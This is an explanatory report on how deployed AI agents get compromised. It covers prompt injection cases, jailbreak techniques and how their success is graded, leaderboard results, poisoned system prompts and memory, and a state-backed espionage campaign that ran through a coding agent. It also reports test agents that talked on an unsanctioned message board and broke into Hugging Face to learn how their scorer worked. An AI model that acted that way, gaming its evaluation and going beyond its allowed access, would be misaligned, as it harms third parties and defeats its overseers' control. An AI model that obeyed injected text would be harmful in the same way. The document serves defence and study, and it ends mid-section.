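# Jailbreaks, altered system prompts and poisoned training data as compromises of deployed AI agents

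## How an agent can be compromised while its code stays the same

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so the text it produces can cause actions such as sending an email or running code. Usually one organisation, the provider, trains the model and offers access to it, and another, the operator, deploys the agent and writes its instructions. The operator might be a bank or a city council. An agent is compromised when someone without the authority to do so has changed what it will do.

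An agent can be compromised without any change to its code. Someone can jailbreak the model by giving it text that gets around its restrictions, edit the system prompt that contains the operator's standing instructions, or plant examples in the model's training data. With most software, an investigator who suspects tampering can start by comparing the installed files with the vendor's originals. With an agent, that comparison may find nothing even while the agent is forwarding confidential mail to a stranger.

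### What decides an agent's behaviour

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine how the model continues any text it receives, and they stay the same for every user until someone trains the model further or replaces it. Most other influences on the model reach it as text. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's messages every time the model runs. The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, including the system prompt, the user's messages, any documents the agent has fetched and the results of its earlier actions. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes from past sessions that the software copies into the context of later ones.

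An agent's tools and permissions determine what its output can do. Once misled by an attacker, an agent that can delete files in only one folder can do less damage than one that can delete them anywhere.

The code that joins these parts is a fairly simple loop. It assembles the context, runs the model, carries out any tool call the model outputs, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop runs the same way when the agent is doing an attacker's work instead of its own job.

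### One request to an email assistant

Suppose an employee asks the company's email assistant to summarise the morning's mail and point out anything urgent. The software builds a context from the system prompt, the stored memory, a description of the available tools and the employee's request. The model then outputs a request to open the inbox. The code checks that this request has the right form, runs it with the employee's permissions and adds the messages to the context. The model runs again on the expanded context and may output the summary, a request to open an attachment or a draft reply. Its weights and the context determine which of these it outputs, not the code, and much of the context is now email text written by strangers.

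Attackers can use email for prompt injection, which means placing unauthorised instructions in an agent's context. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. The sample came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it get past reputation-based filters. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

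An injection can also work without any click by the victim. In 2025 the security firm Aim disclosed EchoLeak, a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. Aim told Fortune (2025) that Copilot picked up instructions from an innocent-looking email while scanning the inbox in the background, then pulled sensitive data out of internal files and hid where the instructions had come from. The concealment should worry an investigator most, because it makes the agent's own account of its actions poor evidence.

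OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) contains another such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, but it is written to make ChatGPT submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time under the same request. An investigator who replays a suspect email once and sees normal behaviour therefore has little evidence that the email is harmless.

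### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The weakness comes from the same ability that makes these models useful. Microsoft (2025) explains that providers train modern models to carry out tasks that users describe in plain language at the moment of use, so anyone whose words reach the model may be able to control it. Theft of user data is one of the effects researchers have demonstrated most widely.

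Conventional systems keep program code separate from the data it works on. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a language model receives everything, whether an operator's command or a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Providers try to mark the boundaries by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that label its role (system, user, the model's own reasoning, tool result). They also train the model to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool results as information, never as orders.

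Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning, and 83% when all the tags were removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, which marked every word as the user's, the probe still gave the same passages 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user, so the style of the text had more effect than its tag.

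Role confusion also predicted whether attacks on agents succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. This correlation could have other explanations, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. They took injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning and had another model rephrase it, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

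When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page that an agent was summarising, it succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Training evidently helps, but when the hidden text imitated the model's reasoning, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Ye and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to track where text comes from. This fits the figures well, although the six models in these attack tests all came from OpenAI, so the results are limited evidence about language models in general.

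Some researchers want to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) observes that fine-tuning a standard architecture does not enforce this boundary, and proposes giving a token a different internal representation depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases known since the 1990s. SQL is the language in which programs query a database. If a website pastes a visitor's form entry straight into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's entry and supplies the entry separately, so the database never interprets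 it as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that a language model does not separate data from instructions. It only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and that line influences the prediction just as the recruiter's instructions do. Marking the CV as data makes this attack harder, but the mark is only another influence on the prediction, whereas a parameterised query forces a database to treat the input as data.

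In practice, the analogy is dangerous because it leads people to wait for a fix. David C suggests thinking instead of a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so the operator has to limit what a misled model can do, using controls that do not themselves depend on a model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

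*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper behind the essay by Schneier and colleagues, traces SQL injection and prompt injection to the same root, a lack of separation between instructions and input. Prompt injection lacks the cure that SQL injection has, and it also behaves differently. The results of SQL injection are predictable and typically stay within the database, whereas those of prompt injection vary and can extend to anything the application has permission to reach.

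Writers differ somewhat on how permanent the problem is. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate it. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Schneier and colleagues say that current language model technology does not allow a fix. Events since then give little reason for optimism. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that in July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, all by exploiting the same underlying flaw.

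### The three routes compared

A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what its training, safeguards or instructions should prevent. It works only through the context and doesn't change the model or the system prompt.

An attacker who alters the system prompt can give the model instructions that it treats as the operator's. The attacker doesn't have to trick the model, because its provider trained it to follow the system prompt. The attacker may be an employee, or someone with an employee's password. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit of this sort when its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025.

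Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to training data to change the trained model's behaviour. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The poisoning may happen months before the operator chooses a model.

| | Jailbreak | Altered system prompt | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The context | The operator's standing instructions | The model's weights |
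| Access the attacker needs | The user's text box, or content that the agent will read | Write access to the agent's configuration, or to the system that supplies the prompt | A way to get examples into data on which someone will train |
| Persistence | One reply or one session; longer if the text gets into memory or into a document the agent rereads | Every session until someone restores the prompt | Every session until someone retrains or replaces the model, though a backdoor may stay silent for most of them |
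| Who bears the harm | The operator or third parties when the user attacks; the user when an outsider does | Everyone who uses that deployment | Potentially everyone who uses the model, across many operators |
| Would a check of the software notice? | No | Only if the check includes the prompt | No, if the provider's own release already contains the poison |

Operators often verify a model file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A matching hash rules out a swap after release, but it can't reveal poisoned training data. Comparing the system prompt with a trusted copy does reveal an edit, provided that someone kept such a copy and that the comparison covers the text the model actually receives. Many operators keep the prompt in a settings page or a database, outside the code they review.

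An instruction that arrives in an email usually has only a temporary effect, but if the agent saves it as a note, the software will feed it back into every later session, where it works much like an altered system prompt for that one user. Companies already try this for commercial ends. Microsoft researchers studying memory poisoning found over 50 prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant lasting instructions in people's AI assistants. One method is a link that opens the assistant with the instruction already filled in, so the user only has to click once.

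Existing security categories cover some of these routes but not others. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems puts prompt injection under attacks that manipulate the response to an individual request, and data poisoning under attacks on the model during training. It has no entry for an edited system prompt, which fits neither heading.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, though people use the two terms interchangeably. The difference matters in an investigation because it helps establish who attacked whom.

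Prompt injection concerns how instructions get into the context. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types them in. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves them in an email, a web page or a shared document, and the agent reads them while working for someone else, who becomes the victim. Indirect injection also scales better than direct injection. Brodt and colleagues note that one poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it.

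Jailbreaking concerns what happens once the attacker's words are in the model's input. Brodt and colleagues treat it as privilege escalation, the step at which an attacker gains powers beyond those first granted. The "privilege" here is a capability that the model has but that its training or system prompt holds back. An attack may need both injection and jailbreaking, as when an email contains a hidden instruction to do something the model would normally refuse. Many attacks need only injection. Forwarding a message is an ordinary act for an email assistant, and no safety training forbids it, so an attacker who wants a message forwarded doesn't need a jailbreak.

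Specialists use the term "prompt injection" differently. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for attacks by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude direct injection, where the user is the attacker. Microsoft classes attacks by the user separately, as "malicious prompts". Incident reports should therefore state whether the user was the attacker or the victim, because "prompt injection" alone leaves this unclear.

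### When the attacker is the agent's own user

Companies that pay for reports of security flaws mostly don't count it as a compromise when a user jailbreaks an agent in their own session. Microsoft's classification rates prompt injection as critical when it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without any click by the victim. If the attacker only influences the output, Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue" and handles it through a separate process. Its Microsoft AI bounty rules exclude injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays its top reward for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product, but excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks researchers to report them through the product itself. OpenAI's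 safety bounty excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*.

There is a sensible argument against counting every jailbreak as a security incident. A person who coaxes rude language out of a chatbot has broken the terms of service, but no one else's data has leaked and the effect ends with the conversation. There is usually no specific bug to patch, either. Counting every such episode would make serious incidents harder to notice.

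The opposing case is that the operator also has something to lose, and the user had no authority to lift the limits the operator set. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards, and whom customers will try to mislead. A customer who talks such an agent into a refund it should have denied has taken the operator's money, and Schneier and colleagues mention agents that people manipulated into selling cars for a dollar. Security monitoring already reflects this view. Microsoft treats a user's jailbreak as a content matter when a researcher reports it, but its cloud alerts for customers list a blocked jailbreak attempt at medium severity under "Privilege Escalation" and "Defense Evasion", the same headings that defenders use for attacks on ordinary systems.

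Those two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bounty rules determine what a company will pay researchers for, which is a poor guide to what an operator should investigate. OpenAI says its safety bounty accepts some risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, including a third party's text hijacking a victim's agent. The positions are harder to reconcile when the agent can do no more than its user could do alone. If an email assistant has only the employee's own permissions, jailbreaking it gives the employee no new access to colleagues' mail. "Breach of policy" seems the better description of that case, unless the output itself endangers other people, which is why OpenAI runs private bounty campaigns on biological risk. If the agent has permissions that its user lacks, a jailbreak gives the user those permissions, which is hard to describe as anything but a compromise,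 even if it lasts only one session.

### Misbehaviour with no outside attacker

An agent can also do serious harm when nobody has tampered with it. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies an internal research prototype as the main driver. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and no outsider had instructed them to attack. To the organisation attacked, such an intrusion may look just like the work of a hijacked agent. But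 the operator has no planted text to find and delete, and restoring the system prompt would bring back the same instructions under which the agent misbehaved.

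## Jailbreaks: what they change in an agent and how their success is measured

A deployed agent's refusal can come from the model's training, its instructions or a separate program that monitors the conversation. A jailbreak may get past one of these and still be stopped by another.

### How providers build refusal

Providers use safety training to teach models to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse requests that clearly enable unauthorised or destructive acts, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords. It also trained the model to make fewer unnecessary refusals. These aims conflict because security testers and criminals ask many of the same questions.

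System prompt instructions add to the effects of training. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. Operators who write their own system prompts can't assume they get the same benefit.

Providers also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that inspect inputs, outputs or internal activations and block forbidden use. These classifiers can greatly change what a product allows without any change to the main model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, and released Mythos 5 without them to a small group of vetted partners.

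In OpenAI's tests before the release of GPT-5.5, persistent experts got the model to fail on biological misuse, but a classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. The product, which combines the model with the classifier, was therefore not jailbroken.

### What a jailbreak changes

A successful jailbreak changes what the model will do for as long as the attacker's text remains in its context. The agent's weights, tools and account permissions don't change, but it may use those permissions for tasks it would otherwise have refused. An access log will therefore show an authorized account using its permitted tools, so the best evidence of a jailbreak is usually the conversation itself.

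*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) cites two reasons that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave in 2023 for why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Providers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between these aims. The second is mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to kinds of text that its safety training didn't cover. For instance, a model may be able to read a cipher without having learned to refuse harmful requests written in it.

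Published techniques fall into a fairly small number of classes:

- Role-play gives the model a character or a story in which the forbidden answer seems to belong.
- Completion attacks present the harmful request as a gap in a document or a piece of code.
- Appeals to false authority claim that an official, an employer or a policy has approved the request.
- Refusal suppression tells the model not to decline or add warnings.
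- Planted examples fill the conversation with invented exchanges in which the model has already complied.
- Encoding puts the request into a cipher, another language or an image, which can hide it from a classifier as well.
- Output obfuscation asks for the answer in a disguised form that a filter may not recognise.
- Follow-up attacks press for more after the model's first reply.
- Optimised text comes from software that searches for strings, often meaningless to a person, that weaken refusal.

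Real attacks usually combine several of these techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, treat each technique as a building block and test the combinations. For single-message attacks, the industry consortium MLCommons instead assigns each attack to exactly one category, which makes results easier to reproduce and to defend to an auditor. For an incident report, a list of the techniques present is probably more useful, because a provider that fixes only the role-play in an attack may still be vulnerable to the encoding.

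Indirect injection can also deliver a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat tool results as more authoritative than user messages.

### How graders decide that a jailbreak worked

People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, an AI hacker announced a prompt-based jailbreak of the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. On most interfaces, when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a tester who receives an answer should first check which model wrote it.

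The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines, is the simplest measure of a jailbreak but a poor one, because a model can apologize and then supply everything the attacker wanted, or say "Sure" and supply nothing useful. Timm and colleagues told their human graders to ignore such openings and count a success only if the reply gave specific, actionable help with the original request. If an attacker asked for one kind of attack software and received another, the graders counted the jailbreak as a failure, however harmful the reply was.

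Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, observed that papers often reported success rates near 100%, and found that existing grading methods significantly overstated success compared with human judgement. They built a grader, StrongREJECT, that checks for refusal separately from how specific and convincing the answer is. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026) found it among the strongest methods on both datasets tested. Another strong method, JADES, divides the harmful request into smaller criteria and scores each one. The comparison also showed that a grader's design can change a study's conclusion even when the judging model stays the same.

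Timm and colleagues used three automated scores, each from 0 to 1. They measured how fully the reply complied, whether it addressed the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the third. They checked this grader against human labels on 600 replies, and it agreed with the final labels on 89%. It wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the published counts of jailbreaks are more likely too low than too high.

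Even a false-positive rate that small can make the reported success rate misleading when attacks rarely work. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a true rate of 2%. A grader with these error rates would catch about 15 of them and wrongly count about 23 of the 980 failures as successes, for a reported rate of 3.8%. A looser grader that counted 10% of failures as successes would report about 11%, more than five times the true rate. Something similar happened on a small scale in the validation, where the grader flagged two successes in a random sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5 and the final human review found none. Human graders had at first marked five other replies in the sample as jailbroken, but reversed all five when they looked again without seeing the earlier labels.

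A grader can also be weaker in some areas than its overall accuracy suggests. The FAR.AI grader missed 33% of real successes in biology but 11% in cybersecurity. MLCommons recommends checking graders separately on each family of attack for much the same reason.

### Universal or narrow, one reply or a long task

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on many forbidden requests, whereas a narrow jailbreak works on one or a few. The think tank CNAS, in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), gives the early ChatGPT prompt "Do Anything Now" as an example of a universal jailbreak, because people could attach it to almost any request. There is no agreed threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a single domain, so a jailbreak that counts as universal for explosives might fail in every other domain.

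A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer may still fail on a fifty-step agent task, because the model has many more chances to refuse and the classifiers have many more chances to flag a step. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on building exploits for known flaws in a browser component. The cyber safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts, but after 27 turns on average. This wasn't a jailbreak test, but it shows that an agent can do quite a lot before it is blocked, so an investigator should examine the steps before the block as well as the block itself.

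The remaining measure is how much money or expert time an attacker must spend to find a jailbreak. A provider can make finding one hard enough that most attackers give up or go elsewhere, even though it can't promise that no jailbreak exists.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested flagship models from four companies in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. For the tests, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request alone, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 disguise the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. Most of the ideas came from published papers, code repositories and online communities, but the team rewrote them because providers patch prompts that circulate word for word.

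The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, of which the team ran 1,500. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks a system to test it) specified the other 500. The team aimed the attacks at 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half of the goals are requests for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half are less technical and plainly harmful.

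Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks first. An attack had to succeed on half of 8 goals in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. The team ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 goals and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
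|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of random attacks. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. Across the ten combinations of domain with the two weaker models, the success rates of the two approaches were strongly correlated (rank correlation of 0.93).

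The prices need some care. The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply that the team spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found were close variants of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore also made a fuller estimate for an attacker who tries one candidate at a time:

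cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds

The attacker tests each candidate 8 times and continues to 103 tests only if it passes this first screen. If 5% of candidates pass, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 tests per candidate. The last term falls when working jailbreaks are common and rises when they are near-duplicates. By this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exception is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

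FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, while the fuller estimate is $206. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is a minimum cost, because no attack on either model succeeded. If all *n* attacks in a search fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3 in *n*, and the team calculated the cost from that limit. Since both models have the same figure, it can't be used to tell which is stronger.

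Newer versions were not always safer. Grok 4.5 had none of the biology jailbreaks that the expert had found on Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other four domains. An operator who upgrades a model to fix a jailbreak should test whether the new version is still vulnerable.

The leaderboard has two large gaps for anyone who runs agents. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can be especially effective against well-defended models. It also tested models only through chat, without tools or multi-step tasks, so the results apply to the model an agent is built on and give little direct evidence of how the agent behaves over a long job.

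### Expert attacks by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, has partly filled both gaps. In April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. The final setup did block every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found in separate OpenAI campaigns.

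CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent work within days. Anthropic withdrew the model from mid-June to 1 July 2026 after US restrictions, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes to a cybersecurity jailbreak.

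UK AISI broke both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 within days at most, while FAR.AI, which also tested their successors, found no universal jailbreak on either. The companies may have improved their safeguards between the two sets of tests, which would explain part of the difference. But skilled people working on one target can also learn from each failure, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed. The safest interpretation of a zero on the leaderboard is that low-effort, widely known attacks no longer work on that model.

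Anthropic calls breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A break "within hours" is consistent with that description, because the team that did it is one of the most practised in the world and jailbreaks used to take much less time. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar 40-fold rise in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request.

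Every system Davies discussed was still jailbroken eventually. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the gains in resistance to engineering investment. Operators therefore can't assume that the most capable model will be the hardest to jailbreak.

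### Results on newer models

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The first version of its paper, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), reports that the strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and that the highest success rate against Fable 5 was 6.1%. Fixed disguises such as encoding hardly worked, which is consistent with FAR.AI's results of zero, also from fixed attacks. The percentages aren't evidence of a universal jailbreak, since an adaptive attack can find a different wording for each request.

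A later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), added Fable 5.1 and tightened the grading. It counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed, whereas the first version required at least two of three.

Anthropic's own testing found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and plans to keep searching while the model is in use. This search is a sensible response to the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, although the GPU hours measure effort rather than how well the model resists.

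### Whether jailbroken models keep their abilities

A jailbreak could succeed and still leave the attacker with a worse model. Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks which got past safety training tended to reduce the model's capabilities. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues gave the loss a name and a definition in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They counted only replies in which the jailbreak had worked, and compared their accuracy with that of the original model without restrictions:

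jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the proportion of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken, so a model that falls from 80% correct to 60% has a tax of 25%. To measure this safely, researchers made models refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. According to a summary by Zhu and colleagues, the tax ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, and was highest for attacks in which another language model rewords the request.

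This finding was reassuring for a while, because a jailbroken model with damaged reasoning might be unable to do the difficult things that people worry about. Zhu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks also damage reasoning in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and used five sets of biology and science questions, which were harmless but required some of the same knowledge as harmful ones. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, through Anthropic's bug bounty and from outside testing organisations. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

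Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used, because weaker models often failed to decode the question. Jailbreaks in ordinary language reduced the performance of every model stronger than Haiku 4.5 by less than a tenth. UK AISI's automated attack of February 2026, which finds universal jailbreaks for deployed systems, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

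These results are limited because all five models came from one company, most of the jailbreaks don't get past that company's current classifiers, and harmless questions stood in for harmful ones. Performance also fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. The largest drop came in a preliminary experiment on an agent task, where a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful performed 40% worse on average under some of the jailbreaks. Small errors may well do more damage in long tasks because each mistake carries into later steps, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

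In chat, the assumption that a jailbreak makes a model less capable mostly no longer holds, and Zhu and colleagues advise providers not to rely on it when they argue that a model is safe. The evidence for agents is thinner, but it suggests that jailbreaks do impair them. An investigator should still not assume that a jailbroken agent was too confused to do damage, particularly if the attacker used plain language.

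### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In the best-known real case, attackers needed only plain language to jailbreak Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which they used to break into other organisations. Anthropic described the attacks in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) dates the activity to mid-September and puts the number of targets at about 30, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

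The attackers led Claude to treat the work as defensive testing by a cybersecurity firm, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The lie was plausible because real security firms do search their clients' networks for weaknesses and try to break in, which is why OpenAI describes cyber work as "fundamentally dual-use". A legitimate test differs from a crime mainly in having the network owner's consent. Claude had only the attackers' word that the owner had agreed, and examining the technical requests more closely would not have revealed the lie.

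The human operators then assigned the successive stages of an intrusion to instances of Claude Code. Piscitello, in *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, quotes Anthropic's list of these stages, which runs from reconnaissance and finding vulnerabilities, through exploiting them and harvesting credentials, to analyzing and removing data. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. Some of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic considers this the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

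This jailbreak would be hard to rank on a leaderboard because the attacker breaks a crime into ordinary security tasks. Requests like these become harmless without the stated intent, and the more technical half of FAR.AI's goals deliberately excludes them because graders can't score them cleanly. The relevant measure here is whether the agent got into the target's systems, which it did in some cases.

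Anthropic's own Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of its models, identified the campaign. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also updated its detection systems to recognise patterns of AI-driven misuse and added new classifiers, which suggests that the existing ones had not detected this kind of work well enough. A target could see the intrusion on its own network, but it could not see the attackers' sessions with Claude Code, which contained the false story and the commands that followed from it.

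## Altered system prompts: how they happen and how to check for them

An agent's model treats the text of its system prompt as coming from its operator, even if someone else has edited it. An attacker who can edit the prompt therefore doesn't need a false story like the one that the attackers who misused Claude Code had to keep up for as long as they wanted its help.

### Why one edit reaches every conversation

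The software sends the system prompt each time the model runs, so an agent that takes fifty steps on a task reads it fifty times. Once someone edits the stored copy, every later session begins with the edited text, whoever the user is. The attacker doesn't have to be present or know what users will ask.

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, gave this attack a formal definition. If f(s, x) is the model's reply to a user's message x under system prompt s, an altered prompt counts as poisoned when there is some set of messages X for which

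f(altered prompt, x) ≠ f(original prompt, x) for every x in X

The larger the set X, the more general the attack. However, the definition is far too broad for an investigator to use as a test, because improving a prompt also changes the replies, and most models vary their wording from run to run even when nobody has edited anything. The definition also leaves out whether the person who made the change was authorized to make it, which an investigator has to establish from records, not from the model's replies.

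### Explicit and implicit system prompts

An explicit system prompt is text that the software sends in a separate field labelled "system". An implicit one steers the model in the same way from outside that field. Guo and Cai describe three implicit forms. The software may join the operator's instructions and the user's message into a single string. In a conversation made up of repeated tasks, the opening instruction may still apply to all the later tasks. Many models also have a default prompt telling them to be helpful and safe, which applies even when the operator has written nothing.

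An operator who checks only the field labelled "system prompt" can miss an altered instruction elsewhere. The instruction may be in the code that assembles the user's message, where people are unlikely to think of it as a prompt, or in a default that only the provider can see.

### How well altered prompts work

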